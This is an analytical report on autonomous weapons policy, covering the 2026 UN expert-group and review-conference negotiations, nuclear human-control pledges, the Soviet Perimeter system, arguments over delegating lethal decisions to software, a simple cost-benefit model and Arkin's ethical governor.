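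Even before that session, the draft had no ban on weapons aimed at people and no longer restricted targets to those that are military by nature. It did require human judgment and control, and it required weapons to be predictable and reliable. The ICRC called these requirements essential and urged states to keep them.

On 3 September the Dutch chair deleted another paragraph, which according to Austria had dealt with manufacturing, among other things. An automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) records the chair's explanation. A non-binding text about binding law was hard to word because some delegations rejected "shall" for sounding like a treaty, while "should" risked weakening obligations that states already had. Austria, Brazil and Belgium regretted the deletion. Switzerland considered the remaining text the minimum basis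 for going further.

The American and Russian delegates sounded accommodating that day. The Russian called the draft "another step in the right direction" but wanted more "fine-tuning". The American's remaining concern was whether the text was "legally sound", and he described the work ahead as "really a technical exercise". He wanted the draft to state legal principles correctly and to make clear when something was not already law. He also noted that the countries in the room were parties to different treaties.

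The changes that followed were substantial. *Росія і США спільно саботують конвенцію щодо військового ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Washington Post investigation, describes about 15 hours of amendments in a closed meeting, where the US and Russian delegations each had about ten lawyers. The amendments removed the requirements that weapons work predictably and reliably, a provision on ethical considerations, and a requirement that a person review targets identified by AI before a strike. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), another account of the same investigation, attributes the removal of the human review requirement to pressure from both countries.

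Of the provisions lost, the requirement for human review matters most to the dispute over delegation. If it covered each individual target, it would have come close to putting a human in the loop. The American argument about legal accuracy is a reason not to present such a review as existing law, which probably does not require it in every case. But the argument does not rule out recommending the review as good practice in a non-binding text.

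More broadly, Washington prefers something like guidelines to a treaty because it considers the existing law of war sufficient, Le Poidevin (2026) reports in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*. Russia, India and Turkey supported that position. A senior diplomat said the American stance had hardened over the previous six months, and two others said Washington had formally approached at least six countries for support.

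The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September. It characterises a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target, resulting in loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". Aurel Sari calls this a mixed success in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from the previous December, required the parts to be "functionally integrated", but the final version requires only that they operate together. Sari worries that a sensor could now count as part of an autonomous weapon, and need its own legal review, merely because it might feed data to one.

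Read literally, "capable" would also cover a drone with an autonomous mode that soldiers never switch on. The Pentagon's rules on senior review cover such a drone in much the same way.

Supporters of a treaty accepted the weakened report as a starting point. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) called it a sufficient foundation for negotiations, although it did not reflect all the progress made. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) counted 76 states willing to negotiate on the basis of the group's text, including 70 of the convention's members, a majority. But those states had endorsed versions from before the last cuts. The same monitor also counts 130 states that have expressed general support for a binding instrument at some point since it began counting.

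### The November conference and the word "elaborate"

The convention's Seventh Review Conference, held in Geneva from 16 to 21 November, had to decide what to do with the report. On the first day Russia blocked the agenda in a dispute over the rights of observers, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). A Russian delegate had already complained at a preparatory meeting in September that non-governmental observers made "accusatory, politicized statements against States Parties", according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* (2026). Russia accepted the rules of procedure for that meeting only, on condition that observers kept to their specialisms and accused no one.

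Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the states that wanted a binding protocol. They argued that governments had not designed the existing laws of war for automated targeting decisions. The United States preferred voluntary norms, Jurist reports, while Russia maintained that existing law governed the technology. Russia also cited a paper it submitted in 2024, in which it argued that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests.

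*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 was weakened behind closed doors. The proposal had majority support early in the week, but by Thursday evening its main provisions were in square brackets, which mark disputed text. On Friday it became a "framework protocol", a term that few delegates seemed to understand, and later an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. At about two on Saturday morning the draft still included a commitment to negotiate an instrument with prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to the words "negotiate", "prohibitions" and "restrictions", and its head of delegation reportedly said that Moscow had given no instructions to agree to negotiations of any kind. By half past three "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and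 restrictions had been removed.

The change of verb to "elaborate" does not itself rule out a treaty, although Løvold, who favours one, treats it as a defeat. In 2019 Russia sponsored the UN resolution that set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the General Assembly adopted that convention in 2024. The pro-treaty majority made the more serious concession earlier in the night, when it gave up its insistence that the result be binding.

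Under the final decision, the expert group will work on an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will not decide its legal force until the drafting ends. Switzerland, which presided, called this a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate, according to Jurist. Because the group must again reach consensus, the United States or Russia could still block a binding text in 2028.

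States that want a treaty sooner could negotiate one among themselves outside the convention, as states did for anti-personnel mines in 1997. They would not need American or Russian consent, but the treaty would bind only the states that joined it, and the United States, Russia and China all stayed out of the mine ban.

### Promises about nuclear weapons

Governments have made much firmer promises about nuclear weapons. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon promised to keep a human "in the loop" for every action critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to begin or end the use of nuclear weapons. Britain, France and the United States made a similar joint pledge that year at the review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In the defence act for fiscal 2025, Congress declared as policy that AI should not compromise the principle that carrying out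 the president's decision requires positive human action.

In November 2024, US President Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their promise is narrower than the American, British and French pledge, which also covers actions critical to informing that decision, such as judging whether a radar warning is real. Neither promise keeps AI out of early-warning systems, so a leader could make the final decision personally and still rely on a mistaken machine assessment.

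Russia does not appear to have made an equivalent public pledge, and it inherited Perimeter, a partly automated Soviet system for nuclear retaliation. The other powers' pledges are political commitments without inspections, so a rival would find it hard to check whether a government had kept them.

These promises are weak evidence about what engineers will do with drones. A nuclear launch is a single decision that leaders already reserve for themselves, and they have little to gain from delegating it. An army that sends out thousands of drones a day has no comparable reason to have a senior person decide on every strike, and it may not have enough operators to approve them all.

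## The argument that designers will keep the decision with people

Neither American policy nor international law requires a person to approve each shot, so anyone who predicts that engineers will always build weapons that way needs other reasons. The usual ones concern what commanders, testers, companies and engineers want. In its strongest form the argument runs as follows:

1. The people who design and buy weapons determine whether a weapon can fire without a person's approval.
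2. Commanders do not want weapons they cannot direct.
3. No test can cover all the situations a weapon will meet in war.
4. Designers and their companies fear blame and liability for a wrongful death that no person decided on.
5. Designers think it wrong for a machine to take a life.
6. These reasons apply to every weapon that could choose its own targets, and they outweigh any military advantage of letting it do so.
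7. Designers will therefore keep the go/no-go decision with a person.

The argument depends mainly on the claim that the reasons for keeping the decision with people apply to every weapon and outweigh every advantage of delegating it. Without that claim, the argument shows only that designers will refuse to delegate the decision for some targets, and people who expect narrow delegation also believe this.

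### What officials and executives have said

The best-known statements of this argument come from three men who helped run the Pentagon between 2015 and 2017. In March 2016 Robert Work, then deputy defense secretary, told an audience in Washington, "We will not delegate lethal authority to a machine to make a decision." According to the NZ Herald, he allowed an exception for things "that go faster than human reaction time, like cyber or electronic warfare".

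Neither of Work's examples directly kills anyone, so on a strict reading the promise about lethal force had no exception. But Work justified the exception by speed, and missiles are also too fast for people to respond to. Scharre (2017), in *Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs Comments on Autonomous Weapons*, noted that more than thirty countries already had defensive weapons that could engage incoming threats automatically under human supervision. After leaving office, Work applied the point about speed to war in general, telling the Center for Public Integrity that no human can keep up, "so you've got to delegate to machines". He had evidently come to accept that a large enough military advantage could outweigh the reasons against delegation.

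General Paul Selva, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told senators in July 2017 that he did not want robots "in charge of whether or not we take a human life". He was stating a preference rather than predicting that people would keep the decision. A senator had just told him that the Pentagon allowed no machine to take lethal action without a human operator in the loop. In the Senate Armed Services Committee transcript, Selva replies that he expects "a raucous debate" in the department about taking humans out of the decision and calls himself "an advocate for keeping that restriction". He did not correct the senator, although Directive 3000.09 contained no such restriction.

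Selva had been firmer the year before. In European-Security's *DoD Studies ‘Terminator’ Weapons Conundrum, Selva Says*, he rejected any weapon whose onboard computer decides whether to use deadly force within programmed limits, which would rule out even narrow delegation. But he was describing American policy, and he warned that enemies might not follow it.

Ashton Carter, who had issued the directive in 2012 and was defense secretary by 2016, made the most sweeping promise. Breaking Defense's *Killer Robots? 'Never,' Defense Secretary Carter Says* (2016) quotes him as ruling out "true autonomy" in the use of force because there would be human beings "(in the loop)". The brackets are in the original article, so the reporter seems to have supplied the phrase. Carter later disowned it, saying "I didn't say a person in the loop" in GZERO Media's *What Makes a Superpower?* (2019) and explaining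 that a person's involvement often means setting the rules the machine then follows. In *The Moral Dimension of AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022), he called the loop wording "technically ignorant and utterly infeasible".

By Carter's own account, then, "never" excluded only weapons for which no person had set the rules. A drone that hunts tanks along one road for twenty minutes would be acceptable. Work complained to Breaking Defense (2019) that campaigners also defined autonomous weapons as unsupervised and independent of human direction. A government can easily promise never to build such a weapon, since few commanders would want one.

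Carter made one real forecast while in office, saying he was "certain our public will insist on a human being involved", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Need for a Human in the Loop*. But his forecast was about voters, who would have to learn how a weapon selects its targets before they could insist on this.

Among executives, Brandon Tseng makes the clearest prediction. Tseng, a former Navy SEAL, co-founded Shield AI, an American company that makes drones and the software that flies them. In the interview *Shield AI’s Founder on Death, Drones in Ukraine, and the AI Weapon* (MacColl, 2024), he insisted that using lethal force "will always be a human decision". When MacColl asked what would happen if the United States changed its position, Tseng called this "a crazy hypothetical" and said no one wanted it.

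A year earlier, in *Written Statement*, Tseng (2023) had told senators that the weaponisation of autonomous systems was inevitable. He described a 1980s Tomahawk missile, which could search for Soviet ships and attack them, as arguably the first operational fully autonomous weapon. This sounds like the opposite of his later statement, but the two are compatible if the human decision is the decision to launch. In a 2026 interview, Masters of Scale's *AI warfare and the race for a million-drone army*, Tseng called the lethal decision "100% a human decision" and attributed that policy to the Pentagon and NATO as well as his company. He added that these systems will not make such decisions "if humans have not allowed them to do so". The argument predicts that humans will not allow it, but Tseng's remark leaves that open.

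### Commanders want weapons they can direct

An army has practical reasons to avoid a weapon that acts on its own. A commander who sends infantry down a road needs to know that no friendly drone will attack them there.

*Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*, an article that argues for a ban, reports that the military's concerns include conflict with the traditional chain of command and failures that spread at machine speed. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, warned in 2016 that something would go wrong "sooner or later". It wanted autonomous systems to let "other machine or human teammates" step in, so it did not insist that a person do it.

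Soldiers already accept some loss of control when they fire artillery. In Breaking Defense's *Should US Unleash War Robots?* (2016), General David Perkins, then head of US Army training and doctrine, said that even for weapons with far more autonomy, the army would make the same checks on civilians, friendly troops and the weapon's likely errors that it makes before firing a shell. Carter compared software to a subordinate who acts on what they find but stays within limits set by their superiors.

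If commanders think this way, they will want to limit where a weapon goes and what it attacks, and preferably be able to recall it, but they will not necessarily want to approve each shot. Their need to direct the weapon is a strong reason not to use a drone that roams a province for a week, but a weak reason not to use a missile that searches a small patch of open sea for warships.

### No test can cover a war

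Paul Scharre, then a Pentagon policy official, described the testing problem in 2011. He warned, in a passage quoted in *On banning autonomous weapon systems* (Asaro, 2012), that enemy adaptation, broken communications, civilians, hacking and malfunctions can all put a weapon in situations its designers did not anticipate. Software without common sense may then fail in ways that no person would. Breaking Defense reports an example that a Pentagon research director liked to use, in which an image-recognition program described a baby holding a toothbrush as a boy with a baseball bat.

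To be 95 per cent confident that a drone attacks the wrong object less than once in a thousand strikes, testers need about 3,000 realistic trials in a row without an error. The result holds only for conditions like those in the trials, so testers may have to begin again if the enemy starts covering tanks with hay.

Ray Ramos (2026), a former US Army Ranger platoon leader, argues in *We Shot the Wrong People* that software calculates probabilities but does not judge. A child crouching by a road could be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb, and a soldier has to infer which from the context. Ramos doubts that more data will enable software to do this. But he limits the argument to close combat on the ground and accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, on the open ocean and in structured airspace.

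Critics reply that an argument based on what software cannot do holds only until the software improves. CNAS's *Statement at United Nations CCW Expert Meeting on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016) made this point about proposals for a ban. A writer in Small Wars Journal (2026) adds that people eventually judge a technology by how it performs under defined conditions, and cites a study of 56.7 million driverless miles in which Waymo's cars had fewer serious crashes than human drivers. The comparison supports delegation in places as well understood as Waymo's streets, but it is weaker evidence for delegation in battle, where an enemy tries to deceive the software and nobody can collect data from millions of ordinary trips.

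The roboticist Ronald Arkin argues instead that machines should be compared with soldiers, who also make terrible mistakes. People shoot out of fear, anger or exhaustion, while a machine that does not need to protect itself can wait until it is surer of the target. Ramos's own experience supports part of this. In Afghanistan in 2009, twenty hours into a firefight, he authorised his men to shoot after snipers, machine gunners and radio intercepts all indicated that the target was the enemy. They fired at the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos concludes that software should have flagged contradictions for him, but should not have made the decision.

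The difficulty of testing is therefore a good reason for engineers not to let software decide when to fire in a crowded street, but a much weaker reason to require human approval for each shot at a radar or an incoming missile. In those cases there are fewer objects the software could misidentify, and testers can reproduce more of the conditions.

### Blame and liability

Carter wrote that when he drafted the 2012 directive, he imagined telling the cameras after an airstrike had killed bystanders that "the machine did it", which he thought the public would rightly find unacceptable. Small Wars Journal's *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (2026) reports a similar worry behind a recent Senate measure. Zaza Tsotniashvili, a professor in Tbilisi, told the journal that Congress was responding to concern about legal and ethical exposure if autonomous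 weapons killed civilians without a clear human decision-maker.

This fear gives designers a reason to ensure that someone can be held responsible for a strike, but that person could be the commander who launched the weapon. Carter considered it unreasonable to blame the seller or user of an AI system without proof of negligence. He recommended documented design procedures, multiple qualified checkers and redundant safeguards, partly because they could reduce the innovators' liability. A company that follows this advice may feel safe from liability when selling a weapon that chooses its own targets.

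American law also protects arms makers from many lawsuits. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court shielded military contractors from liability for design defects if the government had approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier had disclosed known dangers. A firm that builds an autonomous mode to the Pentagon's specifications may therefore face less legal risk than a firm that sells driverless cars. It could still lose customers and staff, which may deter some companies more than a lawsuit would.

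### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers think the problem is more fundamental than finding someone to sue. In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) imagines an aircraft controlled by advanced AI that correctly identifies soldiers who have laid down their weapons and deliberately bombs them, perhaps because it has calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did the same would be charged with a war crime.

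Sparrow argues that nobody could fairly be held responsible for an attack chosen by an autonomous weapon. The programmers could not predict the choices of a system that learns and forms its own aims, the officer who sent it did not choose the attack, and punishing the machine would be meaningless. Others call this lack of a responsible party the responsibility gap. Because a just war requires someone to bear responsibility for each death, Sparrow concludes that armies should not use such weapons.

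The argument is strongest against machines that act for reasons of their own. Sparrow sets aside "fire and forget" weapons, which have a limited ability to pursue a target by themselves, because he thinks they raise no ethical questions beyond those of other long-range weapons. A drone that compares vehicles with a stored profile of a tank doesn't act for reasons of its own either. But Sparrow also criticises anti-personnel mines because nobody takes responsibility for who dies, and that criticism could apply to a drone whose commander never learns what it will hit.

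Lawyers tend to answer that the commander is responsible. Michael Schmitt, a scholar of the law of war, argued in 2013 that a person who programs or launches an autonomous weapon can be guilty of a war crime even if nobody controls the individual attack. Reason's *Killer Robots* reports a similar argument by the law professor Duncan Hollis, that states and their representatives could answer for unleashing such weapons just as they answer for the forces they command. This reasoning works well when an officer sends a tank-hunting drone into a crowded market, but less well in Sparrow's example, where the officer took every reasonable precaution. Danaher (2017), in *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*, quotes Sparrow's objection that officers would sometimes bear the entire blame for actions they had no control over.

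Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, try to remove the unfairness by having a person of high standing accept responsibility in advance for whatever the machine does. That would give the victims' families someone to hold to account, but accepting blame does not mean that the person has done anything wrong. Michael Robillard's *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* instead argues that Sparrow's account is incoherent, because it treats the machine as making real decisions while denying that it can be responsible for them. If the machine's decisions are not real, people remain responsible.

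The lawyers and Robillard make the stronger case about weapons that engineers can build now. When software matches shapes to a target profile, there are still many human choices to examine, even if prosecutors would struggle to prove criminal intent.

Sparrow made the best-known moral argument against delegation, but he did not expect it to prevent delegation. When he contacted the manager of a US Army robotics programme, the manager was quick to insist that a human would approve any decision to open fire. Sparrow thought this would avoid the problem for a while, but that armies would "eventually" give the decision to machines, because their reasons for building military robots were also reasons to let the robots choose targets.

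### Human dignity

Peter Asaro, a philosopher of technology, objects to delegation even when the software makes no mistakes. He argues that the rights to life and due process create a duty not to let a machine start using lethal force unless a person has judged that use legitimate "in each and every case". A commander's judgment about a whole class of targets would not satisfy this duty, so a drone could not be allowed to choose a crewed tank on an empty road as its target, however reliably it recognised tanks.

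Christof Heyns, a South African human rights lawyer, brought a related objection to the United Nations in *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* (Heyns, 2013) and later developed it as an argument about dignity. Heyns (2017) accepts that a person who activates the weapon remains in the wider loop, but objects that a computer then determines whom to attack and when. Heyns argues that the software treats the victim as an object to process, because no one considers whether this particular person should die and the victim cannot appeal to anyone's humanity.

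*Crimes of Dispassion* argues that autonomous weapons dehumanise their users as well as their targets, because authorisation and routine make it easier to commit violence without moral restraint.

Armies have long killed people whom nobody considered individually, which is a difficulty for the dignity objection. A gunner who shells a trench does not know who is in it. Defenders of the objection can answer that the gunner at least decided to attack that trench at that time, but this is much less respect than Heyns seems to want. Arkin would add that a civilian gains more from surviving than from having a human decide on the attack. Jakob Kellenberger, a former president of the ICRC, accepted that a robot might behave "more ethically and far more cautiously" than a person, though he doubted that engineers could program one to follow the law reliably in battle. *Crimes of Dispassion* criticises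 the case for humane machines as too abstract and idealised.

The dignity objection supports never letting software decide to kill people, because improving the software would not remove the objection. It gives no reason to require human approval for shooting down an uncrewed missile. It will also keep the decision with people only if engineers accept it and nobody else will do the work. Palmer Luckey, the founder of Anduril, draws the opposite moral conclusion. Thubron reports in *Palmer Luckey says AI should be allowed to decide who lives* that Luckey thinks life-and-death decisions are so important that they should be made with the best technology available, and that he sees "no moral high ground in using inferior technology".

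### From reasons to a prediction

Even designers with strong objections may not get to decide. Luckey told Angelo (2026), in *Palmer Luckey says Silicon Valley has the Pentagon all wrong*, that companies should not have the power to decide such matters for the country. If engineers generally defer to governments in this way, the outcome depends less on their own scruples and more on official policy, which can change. Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) warned that Hegseth's January memorandum had apparently dropped a requirement for appropriate human judgment, although the 2023 directive still contained one.

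The prediction also has to hold for every team that could build such a weapon. In 2016 Frank Kendall, then the Pentagon's chief weapons buyer, described an Israeli experiment in which a tank detected incoming fire, turned its turret and aimed at the source, then waited for a person to pull the trigger. "It would take nothing to automate firing back, nothing," Kendall said. He expected less scrupulous countries to do it. If automating the trigger is that easy, a few willing engineers are enough to do it.

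In *Pentagon's 'Replicator' gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy*, Bajak (2023) reported that officials insisted humans would always be in control, yet there was little dispute among scientists, industry experts and Pentagon officials that the United States would have fully autonomous lethal weapons within a few years.

Recent proposals to keep people in control also make exceptions. Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) quotes Representative Don Beyer saying that no machine should "ever" have the power to decide by itself to kill a person. The bill he was promoting exempts missile defence, although some air-defence missiles can also shoot down aircraft carrying people. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the American advocacy group ARI, proposes giving a person at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. Commanders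 could waive the rule, and it would not apply to time-critical defence. ARI describes full autonomy as an exception tailored to the mission, and those who predict narrow delegation expect engineers to build something similar.

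## The argument that software will be given the decision in narrow cases

Designers do not have to trust software in general to give it one well-defined job. They need only find a situation in which asking a person for approval is a serious handicap and adds little. The usual candidates are situations where delay is fatal, where a jammer has cut the radio link, or where no civilians can be present. People who expect this narrow delegation can still accept most of the argument for keeping the decision with people, including that commanders may well dislike weapons they cannot direct and that no test covers a whole war.

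In a 2007 call for proposals, quoted in lecture slides from Tufts University, the US Army left the final decision on engagement to a human operator but also wanted designers to consider fully autonomous engagement "under user-defined conditions".

### A missile and a jammed drone

An anti-ship missile skimming the sea at 300 metres a second stays below the horizon of a radar 20 metres above the water until it is roughly 27 kilometres away, which leaves the ship about 90 seconds. A missile three times as fast leaves 30 seconds, and several may arrive together. A captain who had to approve each interceptor would have a few seconds per shot and little to go on except the radar data that the software already has. The software also has limited room for error, because it fires only at objects that fly towards the ship the way a missile does, and in a naval battle most of those are missiles. The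 main remaining danger is that it will shoot down an aircraft on a similar path. Navies accepted this reasoning long ago for their close-in defences.

Suppose a crew sends a drone over a strip of land that the army has ordered civilians to leave, and a jammer cuts the link before the pilot has picked a target. The engineers could have programmed the drone to fly home, to crash, or to keep searching for tanks for ten minutes and attack one if it finds one. With the last option, software decides whether to attack. That option is very useful to an army. CSIS describes the link to the operator as the one critical weakness that today's uncrewed systems share, because most of them drift off course or crash without it.

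The drone is a weaker case for delegation than the missile. Nobody in the drone's crew dies if it doesn't attack, so requiring approval could mean losing the drone and missing a tank, but not losing the crew. The case also assumes that no civilians are present, but some people refuse to leave their homes and others come back for their animals. Limiting the drone to tanks reduces the danger to civilians, though a tank crew may be trying to surrender.

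### Retaliation after a country's leaders are dead

The most extreme case is nuclear. If a surprise attack could kill a country's leaders before they ordered a response, an enemy might hope to attack without being punished. A machine that could retaliate without the leaders would remove that hope. Perimeter, the Soviet system nicknamed the Dead Hand, came close to doing this.

Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, worked out how the system operated from interviews with Russians who had designed and run it. In a crisis, the General Staff, the highest military command, would send a radio station near Moscow part of the codes that unlock the missiles, which would enable the station to act alone. The station's equipment would then monitor whether the link to the General Staff still worked and whether nuclear weapons were exploding nearby. If the link broke and the sensors registered explosions,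 the equipment would compose a launch order and send it through a buried antenna to rockets as far as 600 miles away that carried radio transmitters. The rockets would launch automatically and fly over the Soviet missile fields for half an hour, broadcasting signals that would fire the nuclear missiles without any action by local crews.

The Soviet military tested this chain on 13 November 1984. A communications rocket launched from Kapustin Yar, in southern Russia, relayed the order to a missile in Kazakhstan, and the missile flew to a test range in Kamchatka. American intelligence tracked the two launches, which were 40 minutes apart and seemed unremarkable.

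Accounts conflict on what people still had to do. Blair writes that a small team had to carry out "certain mechanical procedures" and that everything else was automatic. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) summarises accounts in which the system waited between about 15 minutes and an hour for an order to halt, then passed launch authority to duty officers in an underground bunker. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) likewise describes authority passing to a lower-level official. In West Hawaii Today (2012), David Hoffman describes a handful of duty officers who might one day have had to decide whether to launch. Hoffman knew Valery Yarynich, the colonel who perfected the system, and reports that Yarynich had also given Blair key details. Since the two versions partly come from the same man, they may differ mainly over whether an officer who follows standing orders is making a decision.

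Other Soviet officials disagreed about whether the system needed anyone at all. Varfolomei Korobushin, who had been responsible for the rocket forces' control systems, said in a 1992 interview that light, radioactivity and pressure would trigger the command rockets, so that "there was no need for anyone to push a button" (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995, *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985*). Commanders would switch the system on only in a crisis. But General Andrian Danilevich, an adviser on doctrine to the chief of the General Staff, said that the Soviets had explored automatic triggers, "considered them too dangerous and unreliable and halted their development". *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) sets his account beside those of several officials who said the triggers were in place.

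Danilevich gave the clearest reason for keeping people in the system. His objection was practical, so better sensors could have weakened it. He did not say that a machine had no right to start a nuclear war.

According to Ryabikhin (2019), in *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems*, the designers of the Soviet satellite warning system planned a visual channel through which an operator would help to judge whether an attack was under way, but later eliminated it. The chief designers argued that highly qualified professionals had written and repeatedly checked the algorithm, while operators had less training and might be swayed by their emotions. An operator could still report that a warning looked false. The risk was also smaller than with Perimeter, because this software raised the alarm but could not launch anything.

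The United States solved the same problem by relying on more people. Blair reports that, from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s, American commanders had authority to order nuclear retaliation if they lost contact with national leaders and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. Some scholars have since proposed an American Dead Hand, according to *Out of the Loop Again*.

Nuclear planners could leave the decision to a surviving officer if the leaders were dead, but the designers of a drone that may be jammed have no such officer to turn to. Perimeter is therefore poor evidence that extreme situations force designers to rely on software. It better supports the view that leaders will set the conditions for an attack in advance and leave other people, or equipment, to determine whether those conditions have been met.

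### When removing the human check pays

A simple model can show why the outcome differs in these cases. The model is original to this report, and its numbers are invented.

Software flags a target, which is valid with probability *p*. Striking a valid target is worth *B*, and a wrongful strike costs *C*. If a person has to approve each shot, a share *a* of the valid strikes gets through in time, and the person stops a share *r* of the wrongful ones. Each flagged target is then worth *paB* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*)*C* on average. Without the check it is worth *pB* − (1 − *p*)*C*. Subtracting the first from the second shows that removing the check gains if:

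*p*(1 − *a*)*B* > (1 − *p*)*rC*

The left side is the value of the valid strikes that would be lost by checking, and the right side is the harm checking would prevent. The table sets *B* at 1 and *C* at 10, so one wrongful strike cancels out ten valid ones.

| Case | *p* | *a* | *r* | Value lost by checking | Harm prevented by checking | Does removing the check gain? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
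| Missile closing on a ship | 0.99 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.891 | 0.05 | Yes |
| Strike in a city | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.8 | 0.045 | 0.8 | No |
| Jammed drone over an evacuated zone | 0.98 | 0 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.2 | Yes |
| Jammed drone over a town | 0.9 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 1.0 | No |

The first two results do not depend much on the exact figures. In the missile case, the harm from a wrongful shot would have to be about 178 times the value of a valid one before checking was worthwhile. *r* may be too low there, since slow approval would delay mistaken shots as well as valid ones, but even if checking stopped every mistake, it would prevent only 0.1 of harm. In the city, checking is worthwhile as long as the harm from a wrongful strike is more than about 0.56 times the value of a valid one.

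A jammed drone cannot receive approval, so requiring approval prevents every strike, good or bad. Removing the requirement is then an improvement only if the strikes are worth making unchecked. With the harms weighted as they are here, that means more than about 91 per cent of flagged targets must be valid.

That percentage depends on the place as well as on the software. Suppose a program recognises 99 per cent of tanks and mistakes 1 per cent of tractors for tanks. On a road with equal numbers of each, 99 per cent of the vehicles it flags are tanks. On a road with a hundred tractors for every tank, only about half are. An engineer could therefore reasonably let the program fire on the first road but not on the second. The best reason to take narrow delegation seriously is that the right conditions can make mediocre software good enough.

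Nuclear retaliation does not fit the model well. By the time the missiles fly, the attack they were supposed to deter has already happened, so *B* may be zero or negative. Any benefit comes earlier, from the enemy's knowledge that retaliation is certain. Yarynich told Hoffman that it was therefore "utter stupidity" to keep Perimeter secret. A false alarm would start a nuclear war, and *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that there would be little chance to override the system once it was triggered.

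Even in the cases that fit, an army may not know *p*. If the enemy starts parking decoys beside clinics, the percentage of valid targets falls, and nobody may notice until after the strikes. Every drone with the same software will misread the same decoy, so mistakes can come in batches. The army also doesn't know *r* in advance. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* recounts that in 2003 the operators of an American missile-defence system had a minute to override it, but trusted it and let it shoot down a British plane. An army also always has choices that the model omits, such as sending a different weapon or letting the tank go.

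### Whether a wrongful death can be a cost

Some critics would reject the model whatever numbers went into it, because it allows enough military benefit to outweigh a wrongful killing. The civilian who dies receives none of the benefit *B*, and the army that receives it also chooses the value of *C*.

Critics who raise this objection care about who or what decides to kill, as well as how many people die wrongly. Making *C* infinite does not capture that concern, because people who approve strikes also make mistakes, and an infinite *C* would rule out nearly every strike with a human check too. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, list this objection among the main ethical objections to autonomous weapons and note that the Holy See has expressed it.

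The critics' point is stronger as a limit that applies before anyone calculates the likely outcomes. The Red Cross's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people is one such limit, and Asaro argues for a stricter one.

The law of war lets commanders accept civilian deaths that are incidental to an attack on a military target, if they are not excessive. A defender of the model might cite this rule, but it does not justify bombing a family car that resembled an armoured carrier on the grounds that ten real carriers were also hit. The moral objection therefore still stands, though it may have little effect on what engineers build. Under the Pentagon's standard of "acceptable levels", somebody already has to decide how many mistakes to accept for a mission.

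### Arkin's ethical governor

The roboticist Ronald Arkin, who thinks that machines could behave better than frightened soldiers, tried to write such limits into software. His laboratory at Georgia Tech used money from the US Army Research Office to build a prototype "ethical governor", which it described in 2009. The prototype is named after the device that limits a steam engine's speed. It sits between the program that proposes an attack and the controls that would carry it out, and it cannot propose an attack itself.

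The governor receives the proposed attack, data from the aircraft's sensors, outside intelligence, and a set of constraints. Each constraint is a logical statement that either forbids an attack or requires one. For example, one forbids an attack if the software has identified a target close to a cultural landmark. Constraints from the law of war sit in a long-term store, and changing them requires permission from two people. The rules of engagement for a particular mission go into a short-term store.

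The algorithm runs only while a person has authorised lethal force, military necessity exists and someone has assumed responsibility. It then works through these steps:

1. It compares the certainty of the target's identification with a threshold set before the mission. If the certainty is too low, the aircraft holds fire, and it may manoeuvre for a better look.
2. It tests every active prohibition. If one applies, it blocks the attack and reports why. If a known target has surrendered or been wounded, it notifies friendly forces to take a prisoner.
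3. It looks for a rule that requires the attack, such as an order to engage enemy convoys. If there is none, the aircraft holds fire.
4. It starts with the most effective weapon and searches for the release point that would do the least damage while still destroying the target. It discards any release point that breaks a prohibition. If the expected harm is still too great for the target's importance, it tries a weaker weapon, and if none is acceptable, it blocks the attack.

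For the fourth step, the designers ranked targets from 1 to 5 by military necessity. They allowed no collateral damage for rank 1 targets and up to high collateral damage for rank 5 targets. They described these values as purely hypothetical.

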